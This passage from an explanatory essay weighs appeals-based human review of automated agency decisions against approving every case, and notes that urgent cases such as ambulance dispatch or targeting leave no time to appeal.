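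A person can hear appeals without approving every case. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each of an agency's 1,000 decisions, the work takes about five and a half hours. If she spends that time only on the 2 per cent of cases that people appeal, she has nearly 17 minutes for each. The person appealing can also tell her what the software got wrong, so she has something to look for.

However, people appeal only if they know about the decision, believe it is wrong and have the energy to object. People who are very ill or cannot read the letter may not appeal, so an agency would also need to check a random sample of uncontested cases. Appeals also take time. The woman in Austria could wait for a court, but a stroke patient cannot appeal while the ambulance goes to someone else, and neither can a man whom software has marked as a target. In such cases, an explanation can help the family and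 may prevent the next mistake, but anything that could save the person has to happen before the approval.
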